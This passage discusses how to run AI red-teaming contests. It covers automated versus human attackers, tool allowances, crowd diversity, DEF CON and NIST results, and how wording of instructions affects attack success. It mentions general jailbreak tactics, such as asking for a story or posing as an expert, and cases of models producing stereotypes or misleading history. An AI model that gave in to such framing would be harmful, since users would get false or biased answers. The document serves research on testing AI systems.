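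Red teaming is already heavily automated. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming efforts and methods and found that 190 used automated attackers and 38 used people. If a contest pays per break, a human beginner will increasingly compete against software that can try thousands of attacks overnight.

Beginners have a better chance when the host needs knowledge of how people use a system. Ruth knows which medicine orders look normal and which mistakes a busy clinic would miss. An AI tool could help her turn that knowledge into a hundred attacks. A complete ban on such tools would favor people who, unlike Ruth, are already good at writing attacks by hand.

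A host could let everyone use AI and give each contestant the same allowance for it. A $20 allowance for each of 2,000 people would cost $40,000, less than a quarter of the prize money in Gray Swan's 2025 challenge. Rich teams could still spend their own money unless the host required everyone to use its tools. The host would also need a separate prize for the best new type of failure, because otherwise contestants would mostly spend the allowance on copies of old attacks.

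### Whether a broader crowd finds different failures

Kennedy and colleagues argue that companies' own teams are often not diverse enough to find the full range of harms. At DEF CON in 2023, for example, Carlos Moreno, who helps lead an arts nonprofit in Tulsa, asked a model about William H. Murray, an early Oklahoma politician. A tester in San Francisco probably wouldn't have thought to ask about him. The model praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his part in passing racist segregation laws.

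The event's results also suggest that testers don't need unusual technical skills. The executive summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) says the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary prompting. Participants often succeeded by asking for a story or speaking as if they were experts. Ordinary users may do the same by accident and get the answer they wanted instead of a true one.

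These examples show that outsiders can find real failures, as the Korean graduates did when they got chatbots to express a stereotype about them, but specialists might have found the same failures. A company could also hire one historian from Oklahoma for much less than the cost of an event for 2,244 people, though it would first have to know that it needed one.

NIST's pilot compared different kinds of testing on the same applications, which is rare. Annotators judged whether each application broke its rules when faced with scripted prompts, red teamers and people using it normally. The example scores below run from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. NIST warns against comparing one application with another, so only the differences within a row matter.

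| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teamers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel guide | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| Television guide | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

The red teamers' scores were higher than the ordinary users' for all three applications, but for the meal planner, a short list of scripted prompts did better than either group. The results cover three applications and have no margins of error. They measure how much went wrong, not whether the failures were different. They also don't compare a broad group of red teamers with a narrow one, a comparison a host would need before paying for wider recruitment.

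Feffer and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment by keeping the attacker the same and varying the instructions across 22,500 attacks. Instructions that included examples of harm were associated with more successful attacks, while those that defined the harm were associated with fewer. Every attacker was an AI model, so the study can't show which people a term attracts. But it does make comparisons between human events seem less reliable. If one contest finds more failures than another, the reason could be the wording of its instructions rather than the diversity of its participants.

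A host could use a similar design to test its terms on people. It would have to vary the terms in the invitation, because they put some people off before they sign up. Suppose a host writes to 4,000 pharmacists, offering a random half of them $50 each for a serious attempt and the other half a chance at a $5,000 prize. If 100 people in the first half take part and 60 in the second, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the two offers will have cost the same. Judges who don't know which offer each person received can then count the different failures each group found.
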